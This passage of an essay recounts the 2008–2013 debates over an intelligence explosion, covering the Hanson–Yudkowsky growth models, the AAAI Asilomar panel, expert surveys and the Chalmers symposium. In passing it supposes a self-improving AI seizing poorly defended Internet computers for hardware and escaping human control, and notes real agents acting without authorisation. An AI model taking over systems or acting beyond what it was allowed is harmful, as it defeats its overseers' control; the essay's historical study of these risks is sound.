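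Hanson and Yudkowsky had an underlying disagreement about what justifies an opinion on something unprecedented. Hanson's rule was to "test near, apply far", meaning that an idea should pass tests where data are plentiful before anyone relies on it elsewhere. Hundreds of economists had spent decades testing theories of growth, while Yudkowsky had developed his concepts mostly on his own. Yudkowsky asked which ideas tested before humans existed would have predicted what humans did. Hanson conceded that an observer before humans existed might not have had enough evidence to predict it.

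Yudkowsky also questioned whether Hanson followed his own rule. In 1998 Hanson had modelled an economy with machine workers, but he treated them only as cheap human workers, never as faster ones. Hanson replied that economists normally combine the number, hours and speed of workers into a single quantity of labour. That works well enough when everybody thinks at about the same speed, but Yudkowsky was asking what would happen when some workers thought a thousand or a million times faster.

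### The dispute in one exponent

Yudkowsky's 1996 argument is the simplest illustration of how feedback changes a growth curve. In it, the designers' speed doubles infinitely many times within four years. After ten doublings, the designers are 1,024 times faster and about a day and a half remains.

In 2008 he gave a version with calculus, in which the engineers are simulated human brains. Let t be calendar time, s the speed of computers and y the time the engineers have experienced. For biological engineers, y and t are the same, and speed grows exponentially: s = eᵗ. For engineers who run on their own chips, speed depends on y, and y accumulates at the rate s. So

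dy/dt = eʸ, which gives y = −ln(C − t).

This goes to infinity when t reaches the constant C. Yudkowsky said the scenario was not at all realistic and left out the most interesting part, because its engineers get faster but not smarter. He used it to show the difference between running on computers and using them. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had to work with ten-year-old machines, chips might double in nineteen months instead of eighteen.

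Hanson asked whether adding such feedback meant "adding one more power to the derivative". Yudkowsky wasn't sure what the phrase meant, but it is exactly right if the equation describes speed, s. With biological engineers, ds/dt = ks, where k is a constant. Engineers who think s times as fast do s times as much work in a year, so ds/dt = ks × s = ks². If improvements get harder to find, the power falls.

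The following illustration is the author's own. Let I be a machine's intelligence, starting at 1, and suppose that

dI/dt = 0.1 × Iᵃ.

The exponent a combines how much more research a cleverer machine can do with how much harder each improvement is than the last.

| Year | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
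| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

When a is 1, intelligence doubles about every seven years forever. When a is 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the one before. When a is 1.5, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into twenty years, although no real machine would reach infinity.

Much of the disagreement about speed was over the exponent a. In Hanson's account of history, a stays close to 1 for long periods, and the constant (here 0.1) occasionally jumps. Yudkowsky thought a machine that redesigned itself would have an exponent well above or well below 1. He distrusted equations this simple because he also expected bottlenecks and sudden gains. For instance, a slowly improving AI might take over poorly defended computers on the Internet and get thousands of times more hardware at once.

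The equation also makes his argument against a steady climb look weaker. Steady exponential growth requires a to be almost exactly 1, which seems just as unlikely in the abstract, yet the economies Hanson described grew this way for long periods. Hanson observed that dozens of factors usually speed one another up and that growth is usually still exponential. The early rows of the table suggest why the two men couldn't settle the matter from experience. After five years, the three curves differ too little to detect in a quantity as hard to measure as intelligence. Chalmers later made a related assumption explicit as his "proportionality thesis", which McDermott disputed.

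### Would one project keep the gains?

A large exponent doesn't by itself give anyone control of the world, because a whole economy could accelerate together. By the end, Hanson thought "the real sticking point" was whether improvement would stay local.

Yudkowsky thought a program that improved itself would keep most of the benefit, because AI programs shared so little. Two programs that see the same apple each form their own internal concept of it, and neither can use the other's. The designs he had seen at AGI conferences were so different that he could hardly imagine them trading knowledge. Even if AIs learned to trade improvements, he thought people would still fall behind, because human brains could not install them.

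Hanson replied that visionaries always choose incompatible designs, while commercial software converges on standards. He admired Cyc, Lenat's project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, because he thought AI lacked content more than clever architecture. Twenty great insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective, but he thought even this was nowhere near enough for one project to take over the world. He also saw no sign that AI research produced insights at such a rate. In a later post he imagined a genius who discovers the theory of cities, builds a perfect one and uses the profits to enslave everyone. He wrote that nobody fears this, because cities work well by getting a great many details right, and he thought the same was true of minds.

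Both men were partly wrong about how AI would develop. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, but today's leading models are much closer to that than to Cyc. But they learn largely from text that people wrote, which fits Hanson's claim that AI would need to inherit a great deal of human knowledge. Yudkowsky was right to expect little from Cyc, but he had also rejected neural networks, because nobody understood how they worked. He later admitted that AI had become general much earlier and faster than he had argued to Hanson.

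Today's leading models come from several competing companies, which is closer to what Hanson expected than to a single project pulling far ahead. But Yudkowsky expected the fastest part of the intelligence explosion to begin only when a machine could do AI theory as human researchers do, so competition before that point doesn't refute him.

Their disagreement over locality shaped what each man wanted people to study. Hanson expected developers to test their machines as they approached human level and to slow down if necessary. He suggested insurance against the damage an AI might do, and wanted competing projects to buy shares in one another so that losing the race would matter less. Yudkowsky thought that tests on a weak machine would reveal little about a strong one, and that safety required new mathematics before anybody started building. If Hanson was right, Yudkowsky was neglecting most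 of the available remedies, but insurance and shared ownership would have no time to work if machines improved as fast as Yudkowsky expected.

A 2013 post on the economics website Econlib agreed with Hanson that change would be gradual and decentralised if superintelligence came at all. But its author was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible, and objected that "Observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination."

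### A builder's objection

Ben Goertzel was trying to build the kind of machine that Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) introduces him as chairman of the AGI company Novamente and founder of the conference series where Omohundro had presented his chess robot. He had also been the Singularity Institute's director of research, and he wrote that the institute had been good to him.

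In October 2010 Goertzel published a criticism of what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", which IEET, a website on emerging technologies, reproduced. The idea was that anyone who built advanced AGI, himself included, would very probably end the human race unintentionally. Goertzel complained that nobody had set out the argument clearly, so he reconstructed it. In his version, an AGI without a provably friendly design would probably improve itself very fast, and then probably end up with one of the many possible kinds of mind that don't fit well with human values, which are complex and fragile. He agreed that the conclusion followed from the premises, but he didn't accept the premises. He also pointed out that a mathematical proof applies to the real world only under certain assumptions, and somebody has to judge whether those are reasonable.

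Goertzel did think that advanced AGI carried significant risks. His complaint about the missing argument was fair, and it didn't depend on his experience. He knew from experience how AGI projects usually went, but no project, including his own, had produced a machine that could improve itself substantially, so he had no measurement of the exponent either. Dechter's experience had the same limit. In *Is AI scary?* (2013), he was not "remotely worried" about an intelligence explosion and mentioned his many months of toil on an AI algorithm. Such toil shows how difficult the work is for people, but it is weaker evidence of how difficult a much more capable machine would find it.

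Yudkowsky doubted that credentials would have made people listen to him. In one of the 2008 posts he predicted that if he got a doctorate, the critics who told him to get one would find another reason to disbelieve him. The institute had appointed Goertzel, a professor, and begun supporting a software project, but neither had made much difference to its credibility. Only association with famous people, such as the investor Peter Thiel, seemed to help. Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky here too. He thought that expert review was a legitimate reason to believe someone, and that Yudkowsky should try to persuade specialists who could build on his work. He called avoiding the standard credentials about the worst possible strategy for convincing a wide audience.

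Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, partly answered both critics. It identified the main issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much thinking ability a machine gains by using what it already has to improve itself. Yudkowsky discussed what we might learn about these returns from human evolution, computer chess and the progress of chips. He proposed that each side write down its curves for the returns and say which ones were already inconsistent with history. He was now working much more like Hanson than he had five years earlier, although he still couldn't supply the numbers.

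### A philosopher's doubts about growth

The philosopher David Thorstad shares the AAAI panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the rapid growth that is supposed to follow. For machines to leave people far behind, their intelligence would have to grow at an accelerating rate until it had increased perhaps a thousandfold. In one of Bostrom's models, it doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that claims this extraordinary need extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth often levels off. A famous model from 1960 extrapolated the growth of world population and predicted an infinite population in 2026.

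Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving at the usual pace only because the industry put far more labour and money into research. Even a small decline in productivity, repeated over many rounds of self-improvement, would considerably slow a machine's progress.

However, the chip example is less damaging to Yudkowsky's case than it looks. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 made chips two or three million times better, while the research needed for each doubling rose only eighteenfold. If the researchers had been running on those chips, even a small part of the gain would have made them more than eighteen times faster, and progress would have accelerated. Ideas did get harder to find, but not by enough to bring the equation's exponent below 1.

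Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is stronger. If a tenth of a process can't go faster, the whole process can never become more than ten times faster. Suppose AI researchers spend a tenth of their time waiting for experiments to finish. If they thought a thousand times faster, they would get results only 9.9 times faster. Max More had made this point about experiments in 1998, without the arithmetic. The argument doesn't rule out a smaller explosion, and a machine might escape human control without being a thousand times more intelligent than people.

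## What did AI researchers say when asked directly?

Few of the people who argued about self-improving machines in 2008 ran AI laboratories. In mid-2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of AAAI, gathered a panel of specialists to consider the long-term future of their field. Between 2011 and 2013, a blogger and two philosophers asked other researchers similar questions. The answers depended heavily on who was asked and how the questions were worded.

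### Twenty-five researchers and a weekend

Horvitz was partly responding to futurists. He told The New York Times (*Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, 2009) that AAAI would eventually have had to make "some sort of statement or assessment" because so many people were worried about intelligent machines. He compared the futurists' ideas to the Rapture, the Christian belief that Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven.

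AAAI's page on the panel lists 25 members, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell. The list does not include Good, Vinge, Kurzweil or Yudkowsky, though the panel's terms of reference mention Good and Vinge. Two members had written about rules for safe machines. Etzioni co-wrote the 1994 paper on a First Law for software, and Milind Tambe co-wrote its 2001 sequel.

The members split into three subgroups. David McAllester, who headed a computer science institute in Chicago, chaired the subgroup on the pace of progress and the control of machines. Tambe chaired the one on potentially disruptive advances, and David Waltz of Columbia University chaired the one on ethics and law. Nineteen members met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009.

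Tambe's subgroup was supposed to consider the "nature and timing" of advances, but the interim report of August 2009 gives no dates. Estimates do appear in *Smart machines* (Campbell, 2009), a *New Scientist* article about the panel's public briefing that July. The members all agreed that human-level AI was possible in principle, but their estimates of when it might arrive ranged from 20 to 1,000 years.

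### Scepticism and a request for research

Horvitz and Selman reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". McAllester's subgroup suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

The same subgroup wanted more research. Some panelists thought researchers should define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish different kinds, so that they could judge how likely and dangerous each was. Hanson and Yudkowsky had just shown why this mattered, since evidence against a single machine taking over isn't evidence against a whole economy accelerating.

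The panelists also agreed on the value of methods for understanding and verifying how complex systems behave. Verification tries to establish that a system will stay within certain limits in every case of a given kind, not just the cases someone has tested. Weld and Etzioni's planner had offered such a guarantee, but only for a world in which nothing unexpected happened. In *Reflections and Framing*, Horvitz (2014) later named theorem proving, decision theory and program verification as possible tools, and thought that progress with them would be relevant to worries about losing control.

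These requests fit badly with the advice to reassure the public. If nobody had defined an intelligence explosion well enough to estimate its likelihood, the panel could hardly know that one was unlikely. It had better grounds for saying that an explosion was not close. According to Campbell, most members doubted that one would happen in the foreseeable future because no existing project looked likely to produce a self-improving system. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University added that much AI research aimed at "idiot-savants", programs that are good at one narrow task. AI researchers were well placed to know this, but this was weak evidence about what projects might exist thirty years later.

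The panel took crime more seriously. Members imagined a virus that would sit on a smartphone, read the owner's messages and bank details, and then impersonate the owner. "If we could do it, they could," said Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, referring to organised criminals. Mitchell told The New York Times that he had arrived thinking Joy and Kurzweil were "far off in their predictions". The meeting made him want to speak out, particularly about how much data companies and others were collecting on people's lives.

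### The other Asilomar meeting

In 1975, more than 140 biologists and others met at Asilomar to discuss recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists had halted some experiments for fear of biological hazards, and the meeting led to guidelines that allowed the research to continue. Horvitz and Selman shared the meeting's aim of social responsibility and hoped to write an equally crisp report for scientists and the public, but they wrote that "the symbolism stops there". The biologists had faced a sudden advance in the middle of a moratorium, whereas AI had progressed gradually, at a pace its own researchers openly called somewhat disappointing.

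In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman added that biologists could reduce the danger by physically containing their experiments. The biologists could also already do the experiments they were judging, so they knew a good deal about them. The AI panel was judging machines that nobody knew how to build, so its members' experience was less directly relevant.

Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, gave a reason to start early anyway. He told the *Times* that if scientists wait until the two sides are entrenched, as they did with genetically modified food, "people talk right past each other".

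### Comfort without published reasons

The subgroup had recommended explaining why scientists were comfortable, but the interim report doesn't explain this and has no references. People who took an intelligence explosion seriously complained online that they could find nothing from the panel justifying its position.

Hanson then asked Yudkowsky why such distinguished experts disagreed with him. Yudkowsky replied that the report listed no arguments, and that until he saw some, he would assume that specialists in narrow AI had made a snap judgement about a subject they hadn't studied. Hanson thought that world-class researchers almost certainly knew something relevant that Yudkowsky didn't. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had neither published his own case in a standard journal nor asked any of the panelists for theirs. Hanson was still citing the panel against alarmism when the two debated in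 2011, according to a listener's notes in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*.

Hanson was right that an expert's opinion is some evidence even when the expert doesn't give a reason, but its weight depends on how carefully the expert has considered the question. The panelists had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, which suggests their opinions were more than snap judgements, but without their reasons nobody could tell how carefully they had thought about it.

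Hibbard (2010), in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, objected to the reassurance for a different reason. He accepted that people might well keep control of intelligent machines, but he worried about which people would. He expected mass unemployment, dictators with unbeatable robot armies, and a rigid class system in which the rich could buy bigger brains and use them to get richer. He counted both the panel and Kurzweil among the "calming voices", although the panel had used Kurzweil as its example of a radical.

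A full report might have settled some of this. The *Times* expected one later in 2009, but Horvitz and Selman wrote in their abstract that it had still not been issued when a book on the singularity reprinted the interim report in 2012. AAAI's page offers only the interim report and the slides from the July briefing, so the panel probably never published a final report. By contrast, a later AAAI president convened 24 researchers in 2024, and within a year they published a report on 17 topics that drew on comments from the wider field, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025).

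The 2012 book also printed two replies. Itamar Arel, an AI researcher, thought the report reflected his field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough, and warned that dismissing human-level AI might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge was more favourable to the report. He particularly agreed with the panel about improving collaboration between people and machines, which he considered the most important way to secure a good outcome.

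### The chairman who disagreed

The report's "overall" scepticism hid at least one strong dissent. McAllester, who chaired the subgroup that dealt with control, discussed the singularity with the computer scientist Lance Fortnow in July 2009. In his blog post *The Singularity*, Fortnow (2009) reported that McAllester thought it would definitely happen eventually and could happen within a couple of decades. McAllester expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, and that a computer would then repeatedly improve itself. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* reproduces a newspaper report in which he called the singularity an "incredibly dangerous scenario".

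Fortnow disagreed with him completely. He believed people think in ways computers never can, so there would never be a singularity. Both men were accomplished computer scientists, but their disagreement was about whether a human being is a kind of computer. Penrose and his critics had argued over the same question in the mid-1990s, and technical experience hadn't settled it then either.

### Kruel's e-mails

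Alexander Kruel, who wrote online as XiXiDu, began e-mailing questions to researchers in 2011. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) counts 37 interviews. Twenty people gave full numerical answers on when AI would reach roughly human level, assuming no catastrophe. Their median dates were 2025 for a 10 percent chance, 2035 for 50 percent and 2070 for 90 percent.

Kruel also asked how likely "badly done" AI was to cause human extinction. Most respondents seem to have found this implausible. Pat Hayes, a veteran AI researcher, answered "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Brandon Rohrer, a roboticist, said less than 1 percent. At the other extreme, Michael Dyer thought humans were certain to lose their dominance and would survive only if their "robot masters" chose to keep some of them.

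The wording makes the low numbers hard to interpret. By "badly done", Kruel meant any AGI that could modify itself and that nobody had proved to be safe. That definition covers every machine Yudkowsky feared, but it also covers safe machines that lack a proof, so someone could give a low answer because they thought most unproven machines would be harmless.

Kruel also changed the question about dates. He first asked about "roughly human-level machine intelligence", a phrase Hayes rejected because he didn't believe intelligence came in levels. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reproduces the later version, in which he asked about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. This wording is clearer, but a machine could meet the standard without being able to cook or look after a child.

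Many of the people Kruel approached didn't want to take part. He published one batch with answers from three researchers and brief replies from eleven others who had declined or didn't want their answers published. One said he was a roboticist, not a futurist, so he tried to avoid speculation. Another strongly approved of asking for probabilities, but only from people who knew the subject, and said he didn't. If careful people are more likely to refuse, the published answers overrepresent confident people.

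Of the 27 people whose forecasts were detailed enough for a later dataset, AI Impacts classed ten as AGI researchers and thirteen as other AI researchers. AGI researchers were a small part of the field, so they were heavily over-represented. They were also likely to give optimistic forecasts, since few people who expected AGI to take centuries would choose to spend their careers on it.

### One hundred and seventy answers

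Bostrom and another philosopher, Vincent Müller, ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016). They asked four groups when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical ...". They also asked how good or bad its long-run effects would be. The years in the table are medians, and the last column adds together the answers for "on balance bad" and "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

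| Group | Replies | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Average probability of a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 2080 | 35% |
| Two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 2065 | 36% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2050 | 2093 | 19% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 2070 | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 2075 | 31% |

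The last column gives the average probability that experts assigned to a bad outcome, not the share of experts who expected one. An average of 31 percent could come from a group in which everyone says 31 percent, or from one in which nearly a third are certain of a bad outcome and the rest see no chance of it.

Respondents thought a sudden leap was unlikely. Assuming high-level machine intelligence existed, they gave a median probability of 10 percent that machines would greatly surpass humans within two years, and 75 percent within thirty years. The median thirty-year estimate was 50 percent among the most-cited authors and 90 percent in the AGI group.

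The overall figures depend heavily on the AGI group, which supplied 42 percent of the replies. The combined median of 2040 is the same as that group's, while the other three groups gave 2048 or later. If Müller and Bostrom had polled only the most-cited authors, the headline figures would have been a median of 2050 and a 21 percent chance of a bad outcome. These authors gave existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparable, an average probability of 8 percent. That is a third of the AGI group's figure but still high for such a severe outcome.

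People who thought the question foolish had reason not to reply. Dreyfus, who had spoken at the philosophy conference, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of those who hadn't answered to respond, to check whether missing sceptics had skewed the results. Only three did so. They showed no sign of expecting later dates, but three people can't represent the 379 who never replied to the original request. The invitation to the most-cited authors said that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, a title that may have put sceptics off.

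The medians leave out everyone who answered "never". Only seven people said the chance would never reach 50 percent, but 28 said it would never reach 90. If the other 142 all gave dates, half of them, or 71 people, expected a 90 percent chance by 2075. That is about 42 percent of all respondents, so the median for the whole group would be later than 2075.

In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, several respondents objected to the questionnaire's wording. The roboticist Rolf Pfeifer didn't know what "most human professions" meant, and noted that new professions keep appearing. Mark Bishop answered "never" because he thought machines might match people in one tightly specified profession after another without ever matching them in all professions at once. He also suspected that the sample was too optimistic. Tom Ziemke found it odd to ask people who didn't believe in such machines to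 assume that they existed and then judge their effects.

The wording of a question can greatly affect the answers, as an earlier poll shows. Müller and Bostrom obtained its unpublished results from the organisers and published some of them. At a 2006 conference on AI's fiftieth anniversary, 41 percent of 123 people said that machines would never simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". On the same day, only 21 percent said that people would never understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought, although fewer people voted on that question. The choice of audience also mattered. Four-fifths of the 2006 audience expected full simulation of human intelligence to take more than fifty years or never happen, while 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference gave a median of 2040 for an even chance that a machine could pass as human in conversation.

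### What does building AI qualify someone to say?

It was hard to say which respondents counted as builders of AI. Müller and Bostrom wrote that the vast majority of the AGI group did technical work, but when they discussed outcomes, they grouped it with the philosophers as "theoretical" and contrasted both with the "technical" groups. Counting AGI researchers as builders makes builders look much more worried. Respondents rated their expertise slightly lower on the survey's questions (5.9 out of 9 on average) than in technical AI (6.3).

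Researchers' experience is most useful when they describe what current systems can't do and what their colleagues are working on. Outsiders should therefore have given a good deal of weight to the panel's remark that nobody was running a project likely to produce a self-improving machine. The remark justified doubts that such a machine would be built in the next few years.

Experience was less useful for predicting which methods would work. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, 48 percent chose cognitive science and 42 percent chose integrated cognitive architectures, which combine separate modules for abilities such as memory and planning. Neural networks got 40 percent and large datasets 36 percent, though the leading systems of the 2020s depend on both. None of the most-cited authors chose simulating a whole brain, but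 46 percent of the AGI group did.

Some of the most important questions were about what customers would buy and what companies would allow, rather than technology. In his comments on the survey, Dietterich doubted that there would be a market for autonomous systems that act at about human speed, and he expected people to give intelligent machines very limited permission to act. Unlike the panel's report, his comments offered an argument. Companies have since built agents that act on computers and websites, sometimes in ways that nobody authorised.

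AI researchers had no superintelligent machine to examine, but they could test parts of other people's arguments, for example by checking whether any existing system plans to protect itself. A researcher who says that current programs don't do this, and explains what would have to change, gives outsiders something to check, while one who only calls the danger ludicrous asks them to trust experience that doesn't include superintelligent machines.

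Benjamin Kuipers, another AI researcher who commented on the survey, thought that "unknown unknowns" mattered more than anything else in predicting human-level AI. He compared the field to the mathematician David Hilbert's hope of mechanising mathematics, which looked far more plausible in 1900 than in 1935, after Gödel had proved his theorem. Kuipers was warning optimists about unexpected barriers, but unexpected advances can equally prove sceptics wrong. Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency, and that about five years later many AI researchers had changed their minds, largely because machines were finally beginning to see and hear.

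## What did the journal symposia examine, and what did they pass over?

The AAAI panel and the surveys collected researchers' opinions about superintelligence but few of their reasons. Journal symposia could bring out more of the reasoning, because critics of a target article have to explain what is wrong with it and the author has to respond. *Futures*, a journal about long-term change, published a small symposium in 2003, and the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published a much larger one between 2010 and 2012.

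### Five critics in *Futures*

Bostrom wrote "When Machines Outsmart Humans" in 1999, and *Futures* published it four years later. Bostrom, in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, a reply to five critics, restated its three claims:

1. There is a substantial probability that machines will outsmart humans within 50 years.
2. This would have immense consequences for many things people care about.
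3. People should therefore give the possibility serious attention.

Ellen Jenkins accepted the third claim but not the first. She thought Bostrom had confused AI's progress on modest practical goals with progress towards autonomous machines. She was even more astonished that he considered video cameras and robotic limbs enough to connect a machine to the world, when human experience also depends on culture and emotion. Bostrom answered that some people with severe sensory and motor disabilities develop normal minds, although they take in far less information than a computer can. His answer addresses the amount of information but not culture, since those people grow up among others who talk to and teach them.

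The sociologist Steve Fuller accepted the first claim but not the other two. He argued that history depends on knowledge that a critical mass of reasonably well-off people can use, and that Bostrom had given no reason to think ordinary middle-class people would get superhuman computers. Bostrom replied that AI programs would be cheap to copy, and that even a few of them could invent things that spread quickly. Jerry Ravetz thought that anyone who knew how often computer systems malfunction would stop fantasising about ever-smarter machines. Bostrom said this applied at most to classical AI, because machines modelled on the brain would tolerate errors as brains do. Graham Molitor seemed to accept all the main claims.

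Only Rakesh Kapoor concentrated on whether such machines would be a good thing. He called AI "value-less and soul-less" and asked what it would do for the 1.2 billion people living on less than a dollar a day. Bostrom objected that a technology could be hugely valuable if it helped even slightly with one of the problems on Kapoor's list. He agreed that intelligent machines carried considerable risks but said they might reduce others. He considered the net effect "beyond the scope" of both his article and his reply, and added that even if AI did more harm than good, trying to slow it down might not help.

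That was a reasonable limit for a short article, and Bostrom discussed the balance of risks that same year in his paper with the paperclip factories. But the debate in *Futures* was about whether the machines would come and whether they would matter. Only one critic asked about the machines' values, and the reply was mainly that he had set the standard too high.

### Chalmers numbers his premises

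Chalmers first presented his argument at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference organised by the Singularity Institute. He regretted that most discussion had taken place on Internet forums, in popular books and at the institute's workshops, and guessed that the subject's speculative flavour had put academics off. He wanted to make the argument more rigorous and bring it to philosophers and scientists who could contribute.

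He distinguished three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. Equivalence: there will be AI before long.
2. Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
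4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, shortages and decisions not to go ahead. Chalmers thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100 but would have been surprised to see it within thirty years.

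He gave two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and a close enough simulation would be an AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

Chalmers found a way past most of the well-known objections to thinking machines. Penrose and Dreyfus denied that the brain works like an ordinary computer program, but they allowed that it might be some other kind of mechanism, which people might copy. Searle and Block doubted that a simulated brain would have a mind. To avoid that dispute, Chalmers chose to measure intelligence by behaviour, because machines that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

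The extension premise rests on methods he called extendible, meaning that people can easily improve them to get more intelligent systems. Programming and machine learning are probably extendible. Biological reproduction isn't, because getting better at reproducing doesn't make the children more intelligent. Brain simulation isn't extendible on its own either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent.

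The amplification premise is Good's loop, and it depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in a designer's intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the intelligence of what it can design. Suppose people build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, the best machine it can build is at least 10 percent more intelligent than the best that people can build, and so at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself. Its successor can do the same. If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, 49 such steps are enough. To fit them into thirty years, each step would have to take about seven months on average. Chalmers expected the machines to run on much faster hardware than brains, which would shorten the steps.

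He also listed possible obstacles. Intelligence might have a ceiling, or returns might diminish. Machines might become brilliant programmers without improving at anything else people care about, or nobody might build them. He considered the last kind of obstacle the most serious, especially the possibility that people or machines would choose to stop. When he asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the US government might prevent such research, they agreed that it wouldn't, because a foreign power might then get there first.

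### Who wrote, and about what

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* printed 26 contributions in response, which Chalmers sorted by subject in his reply. About twelve dealt mainly with whether AI or a singularity would come. Three dealt with how best to handle a singularity, three with what it would be like, three with consciousness, three with personal identity, and two with links to science fiction and theology.

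Consciousness and personal identity attracted twice as many contributions as how to handle a singularity. Chalmers suggested that the journal's name might have been partly responsible. The balance of his own article also contributed, since about nineteen pages covered whether a singularity would happen, eleven covered how to handle one, and much of the rest covered uploading, or transferring a mind from a brain to a computer. He said he had had the least to say about handling a singularity and what would follow.

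He also labelled the contributors' attitudes. The table combines those labels with his list of their professions. It covers 28 people because two contributions had two authors each.

| Authors | Think a singularity likely | Sympathetic | Mildly sceptical | Wholly sceptical | Unplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 AI researchers | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 philosophers | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 others | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

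Six of the eight AI researchers were favourable or sympathetic, whereas the AAAI panel had reported overall scepticism three years earlier. One reason is that the two groups were judging different claims. Someone who expected no superintelligence for two hundred years could agree with Chalmers and would also have found the panel's reassurances sensible.

The groups also had different members. AAAI's president had chosen well-known people in his field for the panel, while the symposium's contributors were people who thought an article on the singularity worth answering. None of the eight had sat on the panel. Goertzel and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber were each promoting a design for general machine intelligence, so they had reason to think it achievable. The eight also included Kurzweil, whose views the panel had doubted.

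Chalmers was also generous with his labels, counting as "sympathetic" people who merely discussed the possibility of a singularity in a friendly way. Only three AI researchers, and no philosophers, endorsed the claim that one was likely.

In this symposium, Schmidhuber drew confidence from his experience of building AI, although practitioners elsewhere often drew doubt from theirs. He told philosophers to stop discussing the singularity in the abstract because, he said, AI research was nearly there. He cited as evidence his own "Gödel machines", a theoretical design for programs that improve themselves. Chalmers admitted that he couldn't fully assess the design but noted that working versions lagged far behind the theory. He also recommended caution about "bold claims by AI researchers advocating their own frameworks".

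Susan Greenfield claimed authority as a neuroscientist, offering "some reality checks" on Chalmers's philosophical arguments in her commentary. She argued that neurons constantly adapt, so nobody could treat them as fixed parts and replace them one by one. Chalmers answered that a simulation could include the adaptation too. He allowed until 2100 to simulate individual cells and their connections, another century for whatever else mattered inside neurons, and another for the body and its surroundings. Greenfield's expertise is a good reason to expect the simulation to be hard, but she would need a further argument to show that it will still be impossible in 2300.

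Chalmers judged that his attempt to make opponents say which premise they rejected had been "partially successful". Of the seven wholehearted sceptics, only McDermott, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord and the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky addressed the arguments in detail. McDermott thought people should instead be discussing environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war, and Dennett thought they should be discussing our dependence on the Internet. Chalmers replied that if there was even a 1 percent chance of a singularity within a century, a hundred or so people should be thinking hard about it, which would leave thousands to think about the Internet and millions to think about the environment.

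### Do shrinking steps add up?

McDermott had commented on the target article before it appeared. In the symposium he attacked the amplification premise, on the grounds that a series of improvements, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit". Chalmers had given an example of such a series himself when he explained how the proportionality thesis might fail. Treat the gains as points on a scale where humans score 100. The first machine gains 10 points, its successor 5 more, the next 2.5, and so on:

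10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 20

The machines' scores approach 120 but never pass it. (If the figures are percentages, each measured against the previous machine, the total gain is just over 21 percent.) Every machine is better than the one that designed it, but none is close to superintelligent.

Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked a definition. The target article defines δ as the gap between the first AI+ and its creator, which is 10 points in the example. A later machine counts as the next in the sequence only if it beats its predecessor by at least δ, so the machine that gains 5 points doesn't qualify. If every step is at least 10 points, the sequence eventually passes any level.

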